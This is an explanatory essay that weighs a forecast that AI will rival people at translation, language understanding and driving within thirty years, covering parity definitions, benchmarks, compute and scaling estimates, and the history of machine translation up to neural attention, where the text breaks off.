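# Will machines match people at translation, language understanding and driving within three decades?

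## What does the claim say, and what would count as matching a human?

The claim is that within about thirty years, better computers and programs will let artificial intelligence (AI) rival people at translation, language understanding, driving and mathematics. The forecast could be wrong about the tasks, the time limit or the supposed cause, each independently of the others. Machines might master all four tasks but take fifty years, or they might do it in twenty because of something the forecaster left out, such as data. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, counted the large amount of material on the web, along with faster hardware, as a source of progress in the 1990s and 2000s.

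Several scientists have made similar thirty-year forecasts. Soon after Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, put the chance of human-level AI within thirty years at "better than fifty-fifty" in TechRadar's *AI will likely match human intelligence in the next 30 years*. In February 2016, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi went further and said he expected machines to be capable of almost any human job within thirty years, according to a Rice University announcement, *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016).

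Shanahan's version has the more useful form. A timeline, meaning a forecast of when a capability will arrive, is best given as a probability for each date, because "within thirty years" alone could stand for 55% confidence or for 95%. The date of the forecast matters just as much, because the thirty years start when the forecast is made. A forecast from 2000 falls due in 2030, and one from 2026 in 2056. If someone repeats "thirty years from now" every year without giving a date, the forecast never falls due. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, so his forecast could be checked in 2023.

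Vinge expected progress to come mainly from the steady improvement of computer hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected a freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040, wrote in Scientific American that recent developments in electronics and software gave grounds for confidence. In *Future Prospects for Computer-Assisted Mathematics*, Bailey and Borwein (2005) predicted far more powerful hardware and software than they had, and noted that some colleagues wondered whether computers would one day be smarter at mathematics than people. They set no thirty-year limit and did not discuss translation or driving. Shanahan was less sure that continuing the same kind of progress would be enough, and suspected that evolution had found some trick that AI researchers were still missing.

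The tasks come from different lists. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, surveyed machine learning researchers, who expected machines to outperform people at translation, school essays and truck driving within about ten years. Another expert survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), includes both human-level translation and theorem proving among its milestones, with theorem proving expected much later. *AI's rocky start*, a 2019 post on David Bailey's blog Math Scholar, discusses driving and parcel delivery, then theorem proving, which it ironically calls "that pinnacle of human intelligence".

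The tasks differ in how much speed matters. A translator can usually take another minute over a sentence, but a car has to react before it reaches a pedestrian. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing machines with people, uses driving as its example of a task where an answer has to be quick as well as correct.

### The machines and the tests

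Most of these systems are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a new number on. Training sets the weights by having the network produce an answer for an example, measuring the error, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Developers repeat this over enormous numbers of examples.

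A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. An early relative was Google's BERT of 2018. VentureBeat's *Language AI is really heating up* (2021) explains that Google trained BERT to fill in words missing from Wikipedia articles, then used a fairly small amount of labelled data to adapt it to tasks such as finding the answer to a question. Most chat models now predict the next word instead, but the principle is similar. The text already contains the correct word, so nobody has to label most of it by hand.

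Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that their results no longer tell them apart. Saturation can mean that the systems have succeeded at the underlying task, or only that the items were too easy. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) judge the usual machine translation test sets to be close to saturation, while the public still thinks of automatic translation as unreliable. These views can both be right if people remember the bad failures and the test sets contain few items that cause them.

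### Which humans, doing what?

A machine reaches human parity when its performance on a specified task is indistinguishable, to judges or statistically, from that of a specified group of people. The forecast doesn't specify the group and describes the task only in broad terms. "Rival humans" could therefore mean matching amateurs or experts, on typical cases or the hardest ones, in every language and on every road or only some, and at any price or only a competitive one.

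The choice of people alone can reverse the answer. For *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024), researchers gave the same sentences to junior, mid-level and senior professional translators and to OpenAI's GPT-4, then had professionals evaluate the results. GPT-4 came out level with the junior to mid-level translators. A newspaper could have reported that AI now matched professional translators, or that it still fell short of them, and both stories would have been accurate. (GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer systems do better, but the ambiguity is the same.)

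Researchers who try to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, have also had to choose which people to compare machines with, and they have chosen differently. The "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues, as set out in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), has thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a single "well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues would give the machine and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same instructions and tools, then report what share of the sample the machine outperforms.

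Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use a still wider reference group, the whole world's population. They object that "human level" often means the level of whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers. They define the difficulty of a test item as L = −log<sub>B</sub>(p), where p is the share of the world's people who would get it right and B is a base estimated from data for each ability. If B is 10, an item that one person in ten can do has difficulty 1, and one that one person in a hundred can do has difficulty 2. Nobody has tested a sample of all humanity, so they ask an LLM to extrapolate from the people who did take the test. The extrapolations were fairly accurate for subgroups with known results, but extrapolating to the whole world is a much bigger step.

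For the tasks in this forecast, it probably makes more sense to compare a machine with the people who would otherwise do the work than with the world's population. The average person knows no Czech, so even a poor program beats the average person at translating English into Czech. Even among people who do the work, the choice of comparison matters. A self-driving car that crashes slightly less often than drivers do on average might still crash more often than a sober, experienced, attentive driver, because drunk and reckless drivers push up the average.

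The people machines are compared with also vary in how well they do the job. At WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, experts mark errors in both machine output and reference translations, the human versions used for comparison. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found that between 19% and 87% of the human segments from 2022 to 2024 contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. A machine may therefore beat the reference because its own translation is excellent or because the human one is poor.

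Zouhar and colleagues collected texts that current systems mistranslate, such as "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech needs a word for "nurse" that fits the person's sex, and the record makes it clear that these nurses are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine *sestry*, while the human translator got it right. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the human translation on an ordinary quotation from WMT's 2026 test set, also from English into Czech, scoring 100% to the human's 90% in human evaluation.

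The nurses example is weak evidence about everyday translation quality, because contributors to the benchmark could submit an example only if at least eight of ten automatic translations failed it and a human translation passed. Zouhar and colleagues say they are looking for weaknesses, and they do not claim to estimate the quality a typical user gets. But a hospital or a court may care more about the worst sentence than about the typical one.

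Translation quality also varies between texts when the material is less contrived. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts checked how three commercial LLMs translated the ancient Greek of the physician Galen. A passage failed if it had even one critical error. By that rule, 87% of the translations passed for an expository work that had been translated before, and 43% passed for a work on drugs that had not. The technical vocabulary is an obvious possible cause. The models may also have seen the older translation in training, in which case the 87% overstates their ability.

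Ancient Greek is also an example of a restricted condition, since it is a low-resource language, one with little digital text to train on. Zouhar and colleagues describe others' claims of parity in machine translation as claims of "layman human parity" in high-resource languages. The words "layman" and "high-resource" both restrict the claim, and people tend to leave them out when they repeat it. Claims about driving can be restricted too. A driverless vehicle's operating domain is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather in which it is allowed to drive. A car that is flawless on the dry, well-mapped streets of one city, but cannot leave them, rivals a human driver only on those streets. It falls far short across all the roads that a person with an ordinary licence may use.

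A comparison with humans can also include cost. The survey by Grace and colleagues used a demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence, which Slator, a news site for the translation industry, quoted in 2017. Such intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The conditions "unaided" and "more cheaply" matter a great deal. If a professional has to check a machine translation line by line, the saving may be small. A driverless taxi may need a paid remote assistant to help when the vehicle is unsure what to do. Whether the taxi rivals a human driver on cost then depends on how many vehicles one assistant can look after, and that number has little to do with how well the vehicles steer.

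The strictest reading requires a machine to match the best humans on the hardest cases, in every language and on every road, at a lower price. Hardly any human professional would meet that standard. Machines met parts of the loosest reading years ago. A reasonable middle reading is that a machine should match a competent professional translator, or an ordinary licensed driver, in the normal run of cases and in most of the places where people do the task. People who choose different readings can reach different verdicts from the same evidence, and this probably explains much of the public argument over whether AI has "reached human level".

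### Shown once, reliable, in wide use

A machine can also do something once without being able to do it dependably. Schmidhuber recounts that in 1995 a robot car built by Ernst Dickmanns drove about a thousand miles from Munich to Denmark and back, in traffic, overtaking other cars by itself at speeds of up to 120 miles per hour. A safety driver took over rarely, in critical situations. The demonstration was remarkable, but it was weak evidence that a car could do without a driver, because critical situations are the ones in which people get hurt. Most human drivers also cover a thousand miles without a crash, so one good trip is very little evidence of safety.

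It takes many trials to establish that a system is reliable, and an average score can hide how far it is from reliable. Suppose a translation system gets 99% of sentences right and its errors fall at random. The chance that a hundred-sentence document contains no errors is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. LLMs are harder still to assess because, as Burnell and colleagues point out, the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, particularly one with many steps. They regard benchmark scores as no substitute for trying a system out in its intended work.

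Wide adoption is different again, since it depends on prices, laws, habits and trust. Trust may be the slowest of these to build, if Zouhar and colleagues are right that a single critical failure can break it. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, and a 50% chance that all human jobs would be automated within 120 years. Some of that gap may come from how the questions were worded, because a job is more or less a bundle of tasks. Still, one can coherently expect a long delay between machines becoming able to do the work and their being widely used for it. The thirty-year forecast concerns what machines will be able to do, so the part about driving could come true even if a country banned driverless cars until 2056.

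## Why might better hardware and software be enough?

People translate, converse, drive and prove theorems using about a kilogram and a half of brain tissue. If the brain does this by processing information, a computer with enough power and the right program should be able to do it too. Computing has become far cheaper over the decades, so enough of it should eventually be affordable. Nobody knows how to write out the program in detail, but optimists argue that nobody has to, because general learning methods turn extra computing into skill and researchers keep finding ways to get more skill from the same amount of computing.

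### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the thin layer of tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood fairly well what the retina does, and robot builders had programs that did something similar. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an extract from his book of the same year, sets out the calculation. The retina handles about ten images a second, each of about a million points, and picks out edges and movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a million detections ten times a second take a billion instructions per second. Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain.

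Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s, and he was about right. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022 for $1,599, does roughly 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> arithmetic operations per second. An operation is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. The step from retina to brain is much less certain, and Moravec called it risky. It assumes that brain tissue does about as much useful computing as the same amount of retina, and that the vision programs did the same job as the retina.

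Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, revisited the question for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI would be able to do various human tasks. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. One estimates the arithmetic needed to reproduce the signals passing between neurons. Another scales up from a part of the brain that a program can imitate, as Moravec did. The other two are based on the brain's energy use and its capacity to move information. Carlsmith measured computing in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. The neuron method gave 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more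 than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%.

Moravec's figure falls within that range, but the range is enormous. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, does about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, so on Carlsmith's best guess the hardware already exists. His pessimistic estimate of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is a million times higher, and only very rich buyers could afford the million chips needed to reach it now. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the classic pace of Moore's law, the price of one chip will buy that much computing in about forty years.

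### From computing to skill

Sutton (2019) concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power eventually outperform others by a large margin. He argued that researchers like to build their own knowledge of a problem into a program because it brings a quick improvement and because computing power barely changes during one project. Over a longer period, computing gets vastly cheaper, and a more general program that can use it overtakes the one built on researchers' knowledge. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied more on searching huge numbers of moves than on imitating how grandmasters think. Translation later made a similar shift, from hand-written rules to networks trained on text.

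The bitter lesson is a generalisation from history, and someone could always find the next problem to be an exception. Scaling laws are more exact. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a network's error to the resources that went into training it. For a language model the error is the loss, also called log-perplexity. The model gives a probability p to the word fragment that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p over text that it has not seen before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss L falls as a power of the training compute C, roughly

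L ∝ C<sup>−0.05</sup>

as long as the model and its training data grow along with the compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89. A hundred times the compute only gets it down to 0.79.

These returns diminish steeply, but a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in skill. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses on a test set of its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively step by step. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next fragment rose only from 37% to 47% as the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

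Pachocki also concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers can use a scaling law to predict a larger model's loss fairly well, but not to predict whether that model will translate a contract without a serious mistake.

### Effective compute

Forecasters combine hardware and software in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

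Physical compute is the number of operations a training run performs. Algorithmic efficiency is the number of operations that methods from a base year needed to reach a given performance, divided by the number that current methods need. Effective compute is the product of the two, so a run with ten times the operations and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early measurement of the gains from better software. They found that by 2019, training an image classifier as accurate as AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, took 44 times less computing than it had in 2012. Over the same seven years, Moore's law alone would have made hardware 11 times more efficient. The two gains multiply, so matching AlexNet became nearly 500 times cheaper.

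Language models are harder to compare across years, because the benchmarks saturate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b is

score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

where C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability (not compute, this time), D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, α<sub>b</sub> is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Some models have taken both an old, easy test and a newer, hard one, and their results link the two.

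The researchers then separated the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. Within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, the training recipe stays the same and only the amount of compute changes, so the differences show the effect of compute alone. They attributed the rest of the progress to better methods. On their central estimate, the leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and would have gained about 0.3 units without any extra compute. Equivalently, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold every year.

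If software becomes six times as efficient each year, the gain compounds to 6<sup>5</sup> = 7,776 over five years, so a developer could reach the same capability with about 1/7,800 of the computing. Chips that improve 11-fold in seven years improve about 5.5-fold in five. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore have about 43,000 times as much effective compute after five years, and better software would account for nearly all of the increase.

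The 7,800 figure could be off by more than a factor of ten. Taken separately, the three Llama families imply gains of about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold a year, and the full range of estimates runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. Over five years, fourfold a year compounds to about 1,000 and twentyfold to 3.2 million. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so efficiency gains measured on them may not carry over to driving.

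"Software" here includes better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained language models by combining each year's public methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute about 44-fold in six years, which is much slower than sixfold a year. But the models were tiny, and the experiment left out everything that happens after a model has learned to predict text. Patel and Han suspect that better designs helped mainly by stopping very large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't show.

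| Source of the gain | Measured gain | Gain per year | Over five years at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware (Moore's law) | 11× in 7 years | 1.4× | 5.5× |
| Better methods for image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | 44× in 7 years | 1.7× | 15× |
| Better data and designs for small language models (Patel and Han) | 44× in 6 years | 1.9× | 24× |
| Better data and methods for leading language models (Ho and colleagues) | 6× a year (range 1–50×) | 6× | 7,800× |

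Even by the slower estimates, software is improving faster than hardware. Anyone who extrapolates from chips alone, as Moravec did, is probably leaving out more than half of the progress.

### What drove the gains of 2026?

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 analysis, attributes more of the progress to growth in compute than to better algorithms. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, though the very strongest may have used more, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out. Kaplan nevertheless called compute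 perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both claims can be true if researchers need a lot of computing to discover and test better methods. In that case hardware and software aren't really independent, and a shortage of chips would slow progress in both.

Some of the new methods are applied after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In one of them, reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt tasks and then adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. The loss figures don't measure the effect of this training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index based on the method of Ho and colleagues. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Lorica (2026),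 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

Progress in pretraining also sped up in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law with diminishing returns, steady growth in compute should lead to a slowdown, so it can't explain the acceleration.

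OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, so that two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect at once. If so, much of the steep stretch is catching up and shouldn't last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out. The data cover only 13 models from one company, with less than a year of data after the bend, which is too little to justify extending the steep line by three years, let alone thirty.

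There is also some evidence from Anthropic. METR had about eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and interviewed staff, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, and guessed that much of the speed-up came from AI's help with the research. It also warned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program can grade. Literary translation is not such a task, and driving is only partly one.

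### Does scaling work for driving?

Most of this evidence concerns language models, and driving is a different problem. The best direct evidence on driving is *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a 2025 paper from the driverless taxi company Waymo. Waymo's researchers used 500,000 hours of driving data to train networks of various sizes to predict how nearby road users would move and to plan the vehicle's own path. Performance improved as a power law in training compute, much as it does for language models.

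A planner that accurately predicts what a recorded driver did next can still drive badly once its own small errors add up. The researchers therefore also ran closed-loop tests, simulations in which the model's actions change what happens next. Performance in these tests improved with scale too. This is probably the study's most important finding, because it connects lower prediction error to better driving rather than to better imitation.

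The researchers also found that, as the compute budget grows, the model should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the data set. This helps developers a little, because driving data is expensive to collect. But a car has to run its model on board within a fraction of a second, so Waymo can't make the model as large as a data centre would allow. The researchers found that a smaller model could compete with a larger one by generating many possible outcomes and grouping them, but past a certain point the larger model made better use of the computing. Cheaper chips matter more for driving than for translation, which can run on a distant server.

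The study makes it plausible that the general argument extends to driving. But it includes no estimate of when machines will match human drivers, and better results in simulation don't establish that there will be fewer crashes on the road.

### Where the argument could fail

Having enough computing power doesn't provide the right algorithm. A brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for thirty years performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> uses a hundred times as many, and the resulting model still can't do everything an adult can. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks in its subtitle how teenagers learn to drive 10,000 times faster than Waymo. Comparing Waymo's 500,000 hours with the fifty hours of supervised practice that California requires of teenagers gives about that ratio. People may have the evolutionary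 trick that Shanahan suspected, or they may simply benefit from sixteen years of seeing and moving about before their first lesson.

Slow learning matters less for a machine than for a person, because a company can train one driver and copy it into every car, while every teenager has to start from the beginning. If a better algorithm is missing, the forecast could be delayed for decades and then come true very quickly once someone finds it. Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* calls this an overhang, in which the "secret sauce" of AI arrives when the computing to run it is already cheap. This seems right, but it makes the date harder to predict, and cheap computing doesn't help if nobody has the idea.

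Data may run out before computing does. Patel and Han note that there is no second internet to train on, and that careful selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. Low-resource languages had little text to begin with. To get more data, developers can generate artificial text, let models learn from their own attempts, or drive millions of simulated miles. Patel and Han know of no reason to think that artificial text will fail, but they didn't test it. Learning from attempts works best where a program can check the answer, which is one reason models have improved so fast at mathematics. Programs can't check as easily whether a translation has kept the tone of the original, so data looks like a more serious limit for low-resource languages than for mathematics or driving.

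A lower average error also doesn't guarantee reliability, since a model can improve on routine sentences and stretches of road without getting better at the rare cases that cause harm. METR's time horizons measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus calls 50% a low bar because he sees reliability as the central problem with these systems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on work inside the company. At 80% success, the length of real task that AI could handle grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

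Marcus himself says that METR's 80% curve has the same general shape as the 50% curve, but is lower. That suggests reliability lags behind capability but is still improving. A lag of several years wouldn't invalidate a thirty-year forecast. Engineers can also make a system more reliable than its model, for instance by having a car slow down or stop when the model's confidence is low. A system translating a live speech has fewer such options. The reliability objection is still strongest for driving, because human drivers go so far between serious crashes.

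Power and money limit how large training runs can get, and ingenuity can't entirely remove that limit. If the largest run draws 100 megawatts and its demand triples every year, within ten years it would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates. If a run costs $100 million and its cost triples every year, it would exceed the world's annual economic output in about thirteen years. Growth like that has to stop well within the thirty years, and it could stop early if investors lose patience. Ho and colleagues say their own extrapolation could be wrong if compute growth slows.

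The forecast doesn't depend on budgets continuing to triple. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving 11-fold every seven years, the same money would buy about 29,000 times as much computing after thirty years, before counting any gain from better methods. Chipmakers may not keep up that pace, because they are running out of room to shrink transistors and would have to make chips that use far less energy per operation as well as cost less. But even a quarter of that improvement would be a lot for tasks that, on Carlsmith's best guess, a single chip already has the raw power to do.

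## How do machines translate, and why was this once thought out of reach?

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer, the IBM 701, that translated Russian into English. According to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, most people had never heard of a computer doing anything but arithmetic. An operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty sentences onto cards, and the computer printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

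The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. Each entry held one or two English equivalents and some code numbers that determined which rule the program applied. The stem *ugl-*, for example, had the equivalents "coal" and "angle", and its code made the program check the entry for the word's ending. The ending *-a* had a code for the second equivalent, so the program chose "angle". Another rule then translated *-a* as "of" and put it in front, which gave "of angle". With the ending *-ya*, the program chose "coal". The program could choose by spelling alone, without any information about coal or angles, because these are two Russian words that share a stem and take different endings.

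The researchers had picked the sentences in advance and entered only the vocabulary they required. Leon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side of the project, compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk. He predicted that in "five, perhaps three, years" computers might well be translating in important fields and several languages, and he thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Plumb (1954) wrote in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, on the front page of the New York Times, that there was no foreseeable limit to the number of words the device could store. He was more or less right about storage, although the 701's magnetic drums held only about 37 kilobytes. But a bigger dictionary makes ambiguity worse, since it lists more meanings for each word.

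### The box in the pen

In 1951, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first person to hold a research post in machine translation. By 1960 he thought the field's goal was unattainable. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he asked readers to imagine a story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen," and John is very happy.

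In Bar-Hillel's example, "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without noticing the choice, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that one could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring knowledge to the text. The story about John doesn't include the fact that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen and smaller than a playpen, and a longer extract probably wouldn't either. Neighbouring words can even mislead. A program that takes "pen" to be a writing instrument whenever "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

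Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He also argued that the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel conceded that a machine might be capable of the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same circumstances as a person.

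Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and thought that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes occur, anyone who promises translations as good as a qualified human's has to employ a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's output. He wanted agencies to build partly automatic systems at once instead of waiting for full automation, and warned that the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote more bluntly that despite all the progress in hardware, the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

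### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had paid for much of this research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had yet produced useful translations of general scientific text without human help, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. When the Georgetown project tried to produce a useful translation in 1962, people had to edit the output, and the edited version took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human translation.

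The committee printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". Another turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", and listed "onion/bow" among the plants in an experiment, because the Russian word *luk* means both. A specialised biology dictionary would have prevented some of these mistakes, but Bar-Hillel had pointed out that such a dictionary makes the remaining mistakes more dangerous, since the output then looks sensible when it is wrong. In a test with physics texts, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

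ALPAC also doubted that anyone needed the machines. A government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee recommended funding basic research on language and tools to help human translators.

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and convinced many people that machine translation was hopeless. He adds that its effect is easy to exaggerate, because the Georgetown project had received no money since 1963 and a group at the University of Texas carried on until 1975. He also thinks the committee was right that the translations were poor but took too narrow a view of demand, because it considered only what the US government and American scientists wanted to read in Russian.

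### From written rules to learned ones

Later rule-based systems were much larger than the one from 1954. A sentence goes in, and the program looks up its words and works out its grammar. Hand-written rules then convert the structure into that of the other language, and the program fills in words and endings. Systran, which has been in use since the 1960s, is the classic example. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, illustrate the weakness of this method with two sentences:

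*He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her.*

In "He saw her duck", "duck" could be a bird or a movement. The French translation is *Il a vu son canard* if it is the bird and *Il l'a vue se baisser* if it is the movement. Both readings are grammatical, so grammar rules can't show which is correct, and a system that considers one sentence at a time may choose the more common one.

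Statistical systems, which researchers developed from around 1990, replaced most of the hand-written rules with counts. The training material is a large collection of texts with their human translations, such as the records of a bilingual parliament. A program works out which words tend to correspond, and then collects matching phrases in a phrase table. The table gives each French phrase f a probability as a translation of the English phrase e:

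p(f|e) = (times f translates e) / (times e occurs)

A separate language model, built from French text alone, estimates how likely a string of French words is, usually from the few words before each one. To translate a new sentence, the system cuts it into phrases, tries many combinations and outputs the French with the highest score:

score = p(f<sub>1</sub>|e<sub>1</sub>) × p(f<sub>2</sub>|e<sub>2</sub>) × … × (language model's probability for the whole French sentence)

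(Real systems weight these factors and add others, for instance for changes in word order.)

Such a system might split "he saw her duck" into "he saw" and "her duck". If, to use invented numbers, *il a vu* has probability 0.6 and *son canard* 0.5, this translation scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The system could also split the sentence into "he saw her" and "duck". If *il l'a vue* has probability 0.4 and *se baisser* only 0.05, because "duck" usually means the bird in the training texts, that translation scores 0.02. The bird translation therefore scores fifteen times higher. Both French sentences are fluent, so the language model is unlikely to reverse the result.

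The word "football" doesn't affect this calculation, because it comes in the next sentence and a standard phrase-based system translates each sentence separately. The system would give the same answer if the next sentence were about a pond. The illustration by Centrone and colleagues, in which "football" raises the probability of *baisser* to 0.9, therefore overstates what the method can do.

Neural encoder-decoder networks took over in the mid-2010s. The encoder turns each English word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adjusts it to reflect the words around it. "Duck" therefore gets a different vector beside "pond" than beside "punch". The decoder then writes the translation one word at a time. At each step it uses attention, a calculation of how much each English word should count towards the next French one. The network makes a query vector q from what it has written so far,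 and a key vector k<sub>i</sub> and a value vector v<sub>i</sub> from each English word. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight of word i is

a<sub>i</sub> = exp(q·k<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(q·k<sub>j</sub>)

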